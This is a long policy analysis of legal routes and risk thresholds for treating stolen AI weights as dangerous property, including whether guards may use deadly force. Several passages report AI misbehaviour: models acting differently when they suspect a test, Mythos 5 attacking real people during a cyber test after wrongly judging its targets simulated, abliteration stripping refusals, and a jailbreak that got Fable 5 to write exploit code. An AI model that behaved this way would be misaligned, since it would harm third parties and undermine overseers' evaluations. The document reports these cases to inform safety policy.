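### How far open-weight models lag

The time it takes open-weight models to catch up with closed ones sets a rough limit on how long a stolen model adds much danger. The research group Epoch AI measures this lag as the time since the best closed models reached the level of the best open-weight ones. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cyber ability, the group found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

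Government testers have reached similar figures. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

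These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material from public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter on AI and biology, also cautions that Epoch's four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up.

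The lag also varies by task. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 93 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. The science scores are so near the top of the scale that the test may no longer separate good models from excellent ones. Even so, an average lag would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular dangerous ability was still scarce.

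An open-weight model may also reach a level of capability once without reaching it reliably. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took over The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The assessment came three months after Mythos Preview first did so, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of software attack, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

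All these figures start from a closed model's release or testing. If a thief stole a model that its developer was still testing before release, open-weight models could take several months longer to match it.

### Two models from 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took much the same approach with GPT-5 that August, applying its "High" safeguards for biology without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

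Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, which shows when open-weight models passed each of them.

| Closed model | Released | Index score | Open-weight model | Released | Index score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 143.4 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 145.8 | 64 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | 256 days |

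The error ranges overlap, so the exact dates mean little. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 update came out six days after Opus 4 and scored 142.2, too close to Opus 4's 143.4 to reliably tell the two apart. More importantly, the index doesn't measure help with biological weapons. Opus 4 might have given much better advice on growing a virus than Qwen3 while scoring slightly lower overall.

If someone had stolen Opus 4's weights in August 2025, they could instead have downloaded a model with about the same general ability. An agency would have had to test both models on the same biology tasks, with their safeguards removed, to know whether the stolen copy still added danger. By April 2026 the answer would have been easier to guess, because the downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored more than 8 points above Opus 4, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It would be surprising if Opus 4 still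 had an important advantage in biology.

### Should the label lapse?

A guard who shot someone for stealing a model no better than a free one wouldn't protect the public, because the thief would gain nothing new. One could still argue that such a model should count as inherently dangerous property, since the Defense Department's definition doesn't mention availability and ammunition counts even though ordinary shops sell it. But stealing ammunition does give the thief more of it, and may let them avoid the price and the background check.

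Permission to use deadly force should therefore end once a model no longer adds serious danger. The 2025 export rule had a similar limit, since it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. But overall capability is too crude a measure for deciding when to allow deadly force, because an open-weight model may match a closed one in mathematics long before it does in virology.

The designation would work better if it ended after about six months unless an agency retested the model and found that it still added danger. A delay like the one in removing *Brucella* from the pathogen list would then end the permission to shoot instead of extending it. Testing would still take skill and money, and the agency might sometimes let a designation lapse while the model was still dangerous. Developers could still keep the weights locked up, so that mistake would do less harm than killing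 someone over an obsolete file.

Foreign developers would then have some influence over American designations, because a Chinese company could make a designation pointless by publishing a better model. That may be politically awkward, but it would reflect that the dangerous ability was no longer scarce.

The time limit affects biological and cyber risks differently. A cyberattack may take hours, so a thief could use a stolen model for many attacks before an open-weight model matched it. A biological project would probably take months or longer. If it took a year, and an open-weight model caught up after six months, the thief would have better advice for only the first half of the work. An early start could still matter, but because open-weight models are expected to catch up, the biological case for the label is weaker than a test of the stolen model alone would suggest.

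Defenders benefit from the lag as well. The AI Security Institute describes it as preparation time, when organizations with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A theft would cut that time short. This is the best argument for guarding even a model that will be ordinary within a year, and it is strongest in the first months after the model gains a new ability. Some of the danger will pass before an open-weight model catches up if defenders fix the weaknesses first.

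### If the open-weight models are dangerous too

Some open-weight models already give attackers real help, so people are not necessarily safer when the added danger from releasing weights falls. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, published results from a pilot test of AI models by the group Tech Against Terrorism. Almost a third of the models' answers gave meaningful help to people preparing terrorist acts, despite safeguards meant to prevent it.

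Tests of safeguards on open-weight models are not reassuring either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when asked to develop attacks as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it shows the model's willingness to answer more than its ability. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models and found that the most cautious refused almost all the dangerous biology questions, while no open-weight model refused nearly as many.

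Even perfect refusals would give limited protection, because a technique called "abliteration" can strip out a model's tendency to refuse. CTC Sentinel therefore calls for pre-release testing of how well models resist it.

Labeling weights "inherently dangerous property" would not help with a model that is already public. The definition concerns possession by an unauthorized person, and no one is unauthorized once a developer has offered the weights to everyone. It would also make little sense to let guards kill to protect a closed model if anyone could legally download an equally lethal one. If open-weight models are dangerous enough to justify shooting thieves, there is also good reason to ask whether developers should release them at all.

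Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different organizations, since Hugging Face has specialists who can use a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

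So far the US government has concentrated on closed models. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly leaves out open-source models. Drawing on the treaty that bans biological weapons, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Such an agreement would have to include China, whose companies make the GLM, Kimi and Qwen models.

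## How certain would the danger have to be?

A guard would be allowed to shoot to protect model weights only after two judgments. An official would have to find in advance that the weights are dangerous enough, and the guard would have to believe, within seconds, that a particular person is stealing them. The official can take months over tests and hearings, and a court can correct the finding, whereas the guard has only what they can see at the time and a shooting can't be undone.

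The Department of Defense leaves more to the guard's judgment for some threats than for others. To shoot a fleeing suspect, a guard needs probable cause to believe that the suspect has committed an offense involving serious injury or the threat of it, and that the escape would endanger someone's life. With inherently dangerous property, a commander has already judged the danger, so the guard has to judge only whether an actual theft is under way and whether lesser force would stop it.

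Strong evidence of theft can't make up for weak evidence that the model is dangerous, or vice versa. Suppose an official is 70 percent sure that a model is dangerous, and a guard is 90 percent sure that someone is stealing it. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. If guards were allowed to shoot at those levels of confidence, more than a third of the people shot would not have been stealing anything dangerous. Some would be thieves with a harmless model, and others might be technicians carrying a drive of maintenance records.

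### From "not ruled out" to "imminent"

There are at least four standards that an official could apply to the weights, listed here from the least demanding to the most.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What the official would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ability not ruled out | Developers' precautions | Tests that leave open whether the model has the dangerous ability |
| Substantial potential danger | The Defense Department's 1992 directive | Evidence that the weights could lead to deaths in the wrong hands, even if many steps remain |
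| More likely than not | Most American civil lawsuits | Evidence that makes the danger at least slightly more probable than its absence |
| Imminent threat | The Defense Department's current directive | Evidence that death or serious injury is ready to happen once a thief has the weights |

The ranking is rough because "not ruled out" and "more likely than not" describe the strength of the evidence, while "potential danger" and "imminent threat" mainly describe how close the harm is. A complete rule needs both kinds of standard. For example, it might require an official to find that the theft of a certain model would more likely than not create an imminent threat to life.

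The question is whether possessing the property creates a threat, not whether someone would probably die. Most stolen ammunition probably never kills anyone, yet ammunition is on the Defense Department's list of inherently dangerous property.

The directive's glossary blurs the distinction by describing "imminent" as a level of certainty. The glossary gives no percentage, but the directive gives examples involving people. A suspect can pose an imminent danger without pointing a weapon at anyone, if a weapon is within reach or the suspect is running for cover with one. In each example, the suspect could kill someone with one or two quick actions.

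By that comparison, a thief with today's hacking or biology models is still too many steps from killing anyone. An official could reasonably find that both kinds of model are potentially dangerous but that neither creates an imminent threat.

The Department of Defense's 1992 directive had a looser test for the property but allowed deadly force only under "conditions of extreme necessity" and as a last resort. A policy can therefore set a low standard for the official's finding and a high one for the guard's use of force. The high standard still wouldn't protect an intruder who had stolen something harmless from a listed room and couldn't be stopped any other way.

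How sure the official should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm and M the harm from failing to act on a real danger. Acting does less harm on average when:

probability that the danger is real > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the threshold for the probability of danger is 50 percent, the "more likely than not" standard. If a false alarm does a ninth as much harm as a missed danger, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it does nine times as much, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

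When a developer tightens security as a precaution, F is only money and time, so even a small chance of danger can justify it. F can be a life when a guard shoots, but M may be larger too, and estimating M means working out what a theft would lead to.

### A worked example

Under the current directive, guards may fire at a dangerous driver only if the benefit to public safety reasonably appears to outweigh other risks, such as a crash or a ricochet. An official could make a similar judgment about model weights in advance, with more time.

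Suppose an intruder is leaving a data center with a drive, and a guard can stop the intruder only by shooting. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Step | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the intruder is stealing the weights | 0.9 |
| Chance that shooting prevents the loss | 0.8 |
| Chance that the weights would otherwise reach someone who would attempt mass murder | 0.01 |
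| Rise in that attempt's chance of success because of the weights | 0.005 |
| Deaths if the attempt succeeds | 100,000 |

Multiplying them gives the average number of lives saved:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 100,000 = 3.6

If the guard's shot kills the intruder, the exchange is 3.6 expected lives for one. On this count alone, shooting comes out ahead.

Now suppose the intruder, guard and file are the same, but a free model is nearly as good, which often happens within months of a closed model's release. The stolen weights might then raise the attempt's chance of success by only 0.0005, a tenth as much as before. The result drops to 0.36 expected lives, which is less than the one life taken.

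The first four numbers multiply to 0.000036, so only about one shooting in 28,000 would prevent an attack. The rest would save nobody, even though the average is 3.6 lives saved per shooting. About 2,800 of the 28,000 dead intruders would not have been stealing the weights. The total still favors shooting, because the one prevented attack would have killed 100,000 people, but many people who accept the calculation for a single case might reject it when they see it written out this way.

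The example also assumes that only shooting would work. If tackling the intruder would succeed 70 percent of the time, shooting raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, and the second number should be 0.1 instead of 0.8. The expected benefit of shooting is then 0.45 lives. The directive's rule that guards should use lesser force where they reasonably can is therefore important, because the availability of lesser force can reverse the result.

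A hacking model would need different numbers. More thieves would probably use it, and it might help them more, but most attacks would kill few people or none. If the chance of an attack on a hospital or water plant were 0.1, the rise in its chance of success 0.05, and the deaths 20, the expected benefit would be:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.072

### Which numbers could anyone measure?

A security team could estimate the first two numbers by staging break-ins and counting how often guards mistake a technician for a thief and how often the drive gets out of the building anyway. The second number is zero if the intruder has already sent the file over a network.

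Nobody can measure the chance that stolen weights would reach someone who wants to commit mass murder. It depends on who the thief is, whom the thief knows, and whether the file leaks. No stolen frontier model has ever led to a mass killing, so there are no past cases to estimate from. The estimate could also be too low, because a thief might post the weights online, where many people could try to use them. If half of all thefts led to an attempt, the answer in the biological example would be 180 lives instead of 3.6.

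Researchers could in principle measure part of the rise in the chance of success, but they would need enormous trials. Suppose 1 percent of people succeed without the model and 1.5 percent succeed with it, which is the rise of 0.005 in the example. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other. Even a huge trial would have to use a harmless substitute for the weapon, so it would miss some of the obstacles a real attacker faces.

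The number of deaths is uncertain too, though past epidemics give some idea of the range.

These gaps matter because the errors multiply. If the third and fourth numbers could each be ten times higher or lower than in the example, the result could be anywhere from 0.036 to 360 lives. Two careful officials could therefore assess the same model and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

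The link between theft and harm is stronger for weapon-grade plutonium. The guard's chances of identifying and stopping the thief would be much the same. But fewer people have an innocent or commercial reason to steal plutonium, so it is more likely to reach someone who wants a weapon. That person can't make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, so the theft raises the chance of success from almost nothing. The increase may still be modest, since building a working bomb is hard, but no free substitute will appear six months later and cut that increase tenfold. Specialists have also weighed the material and know what it can do.

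Police might also recover the plutonium before anyone finishes a bomb, which lowers the expected deaths. Even so, an official who wants to protect plutonium doesn't need the exact value of each step, because several are clearly large. A decision about model weights, however, can depend on the exact size of two very small numbers.

### When expected lives give the wrong answer

This method can fail when the possible harm is very large. If the 100,000 deaths are replaced with the deaths of all 8 billion people alive, and the first two numbers stay the same, shooting saves more than one expected life even if the theft raises the chance of that outcome by just one in 5.8 billion. Nobody could show that a stolen model, or a stolen microbiology textbook, adds less risk than that, so the calculation would allow guards to shoot people for carrying almost anything.

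An official could guard against this by refusing to multiply guessed probabilities and requiring some positive evidence for each step, such as a test in which people using the model got past a real obstacle. A possible route to human extinction would still be a good reason for research and better security, but it could not justify killing an intruder merely because no one had proved its probability was zero.

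Demanding near certainty would be the opposite mistake. If the law required proof that a stolen model would lead to deaths, the only convincing proof might be an attack, and protection would come too late. Health officials moved Nipah virus into the most protected group on the pathogen list because of how it spreads and kills, without waiting for anyone to use it as a weapon. An AI agency could likewise require strong evidence about what a model can do, even though nobody can predict who might steal it.

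Counting lives also leaves out moral differences between the people who might die. Self-defense law, for example, often allows one innocent person to kill several attackers. A thief who knowingly steals a model for a mass murderer arguably has less claim to protection than the potential victims. That argument is much weaker for a courier who thinks the drive holds ordinary business files, and a guard usually can't tell the two apart.

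### How tests can mislead

Nobody can measure the thief's plans, so the official finding would depend mostly on tests of the model, which can understate or overstate the danger.

When testers fail to bring out all that a model can do, which is called weak elicitation, the model looks safer than it is. Testers usually have a deadline, but a thief who holds the weights can keep trying for months. A low score after a week of testing is therefore poor evidence of what the thief could get the model to do.

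A test can also become so easy that the best closed and free models all score near the top. An official might then conclude that a stolen closed model adds no danger beyond that of the free ones, even if it would be far more useful on harder work. The same scores could also alarm an official who took them as proof that anyone with the model could complete a project, when they show only that the model can answer the questions on that test.

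Tests that are easier than real life, such as attacking a simulated network with no security staff, are useful for comparing models but can make a real attack look more likely to succeed than it is.

A newer problem is that a model that suspects it is being tested might hold back an ability or behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere. Anthropic looked for signs of such suspicion inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behavior. An AI judge found that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the report gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or even in which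 direction.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that it is also becoming harder to see why a model behaves as it does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, testers will have more trouble telling whether a model can't do something or is choosing not to.

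A model that suspects a test may also behave worse. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

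Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence, even though a developer might argue that such an attack doesn't count because the model thought nobody was real. That seems right for judging whether an agent is safe to run. The recommendation matters less for judging whether stolen weights are dangerous in the hands of someone who wants the attack to happen, because the main question then is whether the model can carry it out.

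Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an agency tests 200 models, of which 10 have a lethal ability. Its test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others:

- dangerous models flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- harmless models flagged: 190 × 0.1 = 19
- share of flagged models that are dangerous: 9 ÷ 28 ≈ 32%

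A model flagged by this test would still be more likely to be harmless than dangerous. If the agency then gave the 28 flagged models a second, independent test with the same error rates, about 8.1 dangerous and 1.9 harmless ones would be flagged again, and the dangerous share of flagged models would rise to 81 percent. The second test has to be different in kind, because the same models will be misjudged twice if both tests share a flaw. A second team might run a laboratory trial after a written test, or attack a staffed copy of a water plant after an unstaffed one.

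### How much risk is acceptable?

The main AI safety bill before Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Members of both parties introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026), one of its sponsors.

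The bill sets the size of a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures California uses. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-thousand risk might both be material.

The bill's approach would allow a large risk if the benefits were larger. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is 100 expected deaths, and its medical uses would save 1,000 people. Counting only lives, the benefits would be ten times the expected deaths. Someone who thinks society should never accept that chance of a million deaths would need a different rule, one that caps the probability of catastrophe regardless of the benefits.

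Weighing benefits makes sense when a government decides whether a company may release a model. It is much less useful for assessing the risk of theft, because a stolen copy adds little legitimate benefit. A model could therefore easily pass the bill's test and still be very dangerous if stolen.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, has similar figures. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that the figures came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz (2026) reprints Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and calls the thresholds a compromise between worried people, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. Neither bill's figures are based on a calculation of how much risk the public should bear.

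### Who has to prove it?

The two bills differ most over who must prove what before the government can stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must do first | Make a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Show the court a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe |
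| Who bears the burden | The Secretary, at a hearing after the order, if the developer asks for one | The Commerce Department, before the order |
| How the court decides | Upholds a final order unless it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Decides every question without deference to the department |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too urgent. It could then ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill's definitions don't explain that phrase, so courts might have to decide how it compares with "more likely than not".

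The FRONTIER Act defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is easier to show than an impending catastrophe, because a model can pose a present risk of an attack that is years away. The Defense Department's phrase, "imminent threat of death", refers more directly to the harm. A finding under the Act therefore wouldn't automatically meet the department's test.

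The orders would also expire, a provisional one after at most 45 days and a final one after at most 90. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, another of the bill's sponsors, explains that the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. A designation of weights would work much the same way if it lapsed without a retest.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic publicly called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models, but its draft bill would make that power hard to use. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

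The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider how leaving the model available would harm the public, as reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). In the earlier formula, the judge would have to count the harm from a false alarm but wouldn't be required to count the harm from a missed danger.

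Cimino defended a demanding test, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the draft to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and that the government should block a model first and argue in court afterward. He thought the government had already done this with Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.

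For a temporary halt, the FRONTIER Act's order of events is better. A developer can restart a model after 45 days if the Secretary was wrong, while a court may need weeks to understand a danger that is already present. The hearing and the time limits reduce the risk that the Secretary will misuse the power.

Anthropic's approach has more to recommend it for a designation that lets guards shoot. The official would make the finding before any theft, so a judge would usually have time to examine it without deferring to the agency. Meanwhile, the guards could protect the weights with locked doors and lesser force. But the judge would have to ignore the billion dollars of property damage and consider both the people a theft might kill and the harm from the designation.

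### What each effect of a label would require

Limits on possession should require a finding that a model is more likely than not to give serious help to someone trying to kill many people, beyond what free models and other sources offer. The finding should come from tests without safeguards, and the developer should be able to challenge it. When early results are alarming but incomplete, a short provisional limit would be reasonable on less evidence, as in the FRONTIER Act. If testers can't rule out a dangerous ability, that should lead to more tests and better security, but it shouldn't by itself be enough for a lasting ban on holding or sharing the weights.

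**Secrecy** should require a separate finding for each kind of information, because a dangerous model doesn't make every fact about it dangerous. An official should have to show that publishing a particular training method or test result would probably give an attacker real help. Weaker evidence could justify a brief delay, since nobody can take back a publication. Independent testers should still have access to the withheld information. Otherwise the agency could keep a model secret because its danger was uncertain, and nobody else could resolve the uncertainty.

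**Deadly force** should require the most certainty. "Substantial potential danger" is too low a standard when a mistake can kill someone, and "more likely than not" is too low if it applies only to the model's score on a test. The official should have strong evidence, from at least two different kinds of test, that an unauthorized holder could soon cause deaths without overcoming another major obstacle. The evidence should also show that free models wouldn't give the holder nearly the same ability. Before shooting someone, the guard would also need good reason to believe that the person was taking those weights and that nothing less would stop them.

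## By what legal route could weights be designated, and what happened when the US government restricted two models?

No American official can place a private company's model weights in a single class that lets guards shoot, limits possession and imposes secrecy. Several bodies of law could each produce one of these effects, but each has its own decision-maker and test. Export control was first seriously tried in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, on evidence it didn't publish. The order controlled who could use the models but did not classify their weights as dangerous property.

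| Route | Who acts | Finding needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently dangerous property | A military commander | Imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm in unauthorized hands | Defense Department guards may use deadly force against theft |
| Asset vital to national security | The President | The same threat, plus serious jeopardy to a defense mission | The same |
| New AI statute | Congress, then an agency | Whatever Congress chooses | Whatever Congress chooses, within the Constitution |
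| Atomic Energy Act secrecy | Nobody needs to act first | The information concerns nuclear weapons | Secrecy |
| Export control by letter | The Commerce Department | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | A license to send the item abroad or release it to foreigners |
| Mandatory security standards | Congress, then a regulator | The model is high-risk | A duty to protect the weights, with no new power to use force |

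### Weights in military custody

A commander could act soonest, by classifying a copy of the weights held on a military base as inherently dangerous property. The President could designate that copy, or weights that belong to a company, as vital assets, though the company's own guards would gain no new powers. Tests have not yet shown that any model poses the imminent threat to life that both decisions require.

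Government guards must also obey the Fourth Amendment, regardless of what a designation permits. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect without probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. A court reviewing a shooting over a stolen drive would probably decide for itself whether the theft endangered anyone's life, rather than rely on the designation.

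### A new statute

Congress could create a legal class for AI and choose its legal effects. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe one version, which they call approval regulation. A developer would need the government's permission to train a frontier model, publish its weights or sell access to it. One of their examples is nuclear licensing, in which a company needs one approval to build a reactor and another to run it.

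A licensing law would limit possession of weights but give guards no new powers. Congress also addressed these matters separately for nuclear material. One section of the Atomic Energy Act defines special nuclear material, and another lets the Energy Department arm its guards. An AI statute could similarly define the weights it covers without authorizing armed guards.

Members of Congress have mostly proposed powers to stop models from running. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That would do little against theft, because the weights remain on disk after a shutdown and a thief who takes them can start the model again.

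### Secret from the moment of creation

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The Act makes it a crime to share such information with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that it will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

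Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, consider how this might apply to AI. A model that explains how to build a bomb may be communicating secret data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public documents. If anyone can retrieve that explanation from an open-weight model, the weights might be secret as soon as training puts the information into them. If a closed model's filters block the explanation, perhaps only its unfiltered answers are secret.

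This distinction causes a problem when a closed model is stolen, because the thief gets it without its filters. By the same reasoning, the stolen file might then count as a nuclear secret, even though the developer had stored the same file as ordinary property. A developer might not know that its model had derived information the Energy Department considers secret. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They also suggest that companies that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI would struggle to deny that they had reason to expect harm.

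Their main precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works, after interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The government sued to stop publication. It conceded that much of the material was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

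The injunction lasted about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published similar information from another source, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional, so the case is weak precedent. It is better evidence of how secrecy fails in practice, because the court had nothing left to protect once a second source was public. Similarly, restricting a closed model no longer contains a dangerous ability once an open-weight model matches it.

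The doctrine has two further limits as a route for designating weights. It covers only nuclear information, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a virus or attack a hospital's network. It also imposes secrecy, which doesn't by itself authorize the Energy Department's guards to shoot. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can get a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest putting more effort into controlling the later steps toward a weapon.

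### Security rules without a special class

A government that mainly wants to prevent theft could simply require developers to protect their weights. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that such systems depend on a capable body in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks, and penalties for violations. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

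The study also found that good systems base their requirements on each company's risk and resources, and include open consultation with the companies. It then sketched four arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
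| Certification by an industry body | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that volunteer | Low | Low |

Under the first arrangement, Congress would create an AI security institute in the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model and assess the risks, and the institute would assign the model to a tier. The developer would then submit a security plan and undergo inspections, and government teams would test its security by trying to break in. Penalties would start with a plan to correct the faults and rise to suspension of operations. The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgments, because nobody has tried any of these systems on frontier AI developers.

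This route suits the problem of theft better than the others because inspectors can require a company to fix unpatched servers and badly controlled passwords, which guards can't fix. The finding can also be more modest, since a mistake would cost the developer money rather than kill someone. But only the first arrangement would be mandatory for every developer of a high-risk model, and Mitch and colleagues conclude that it would need new legislation.

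### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked a lot of cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive use. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a system for the government to vet the most advanced models before release. Participation was voluntary for developers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

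At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

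The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the two sides' very different accounts of this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

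Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

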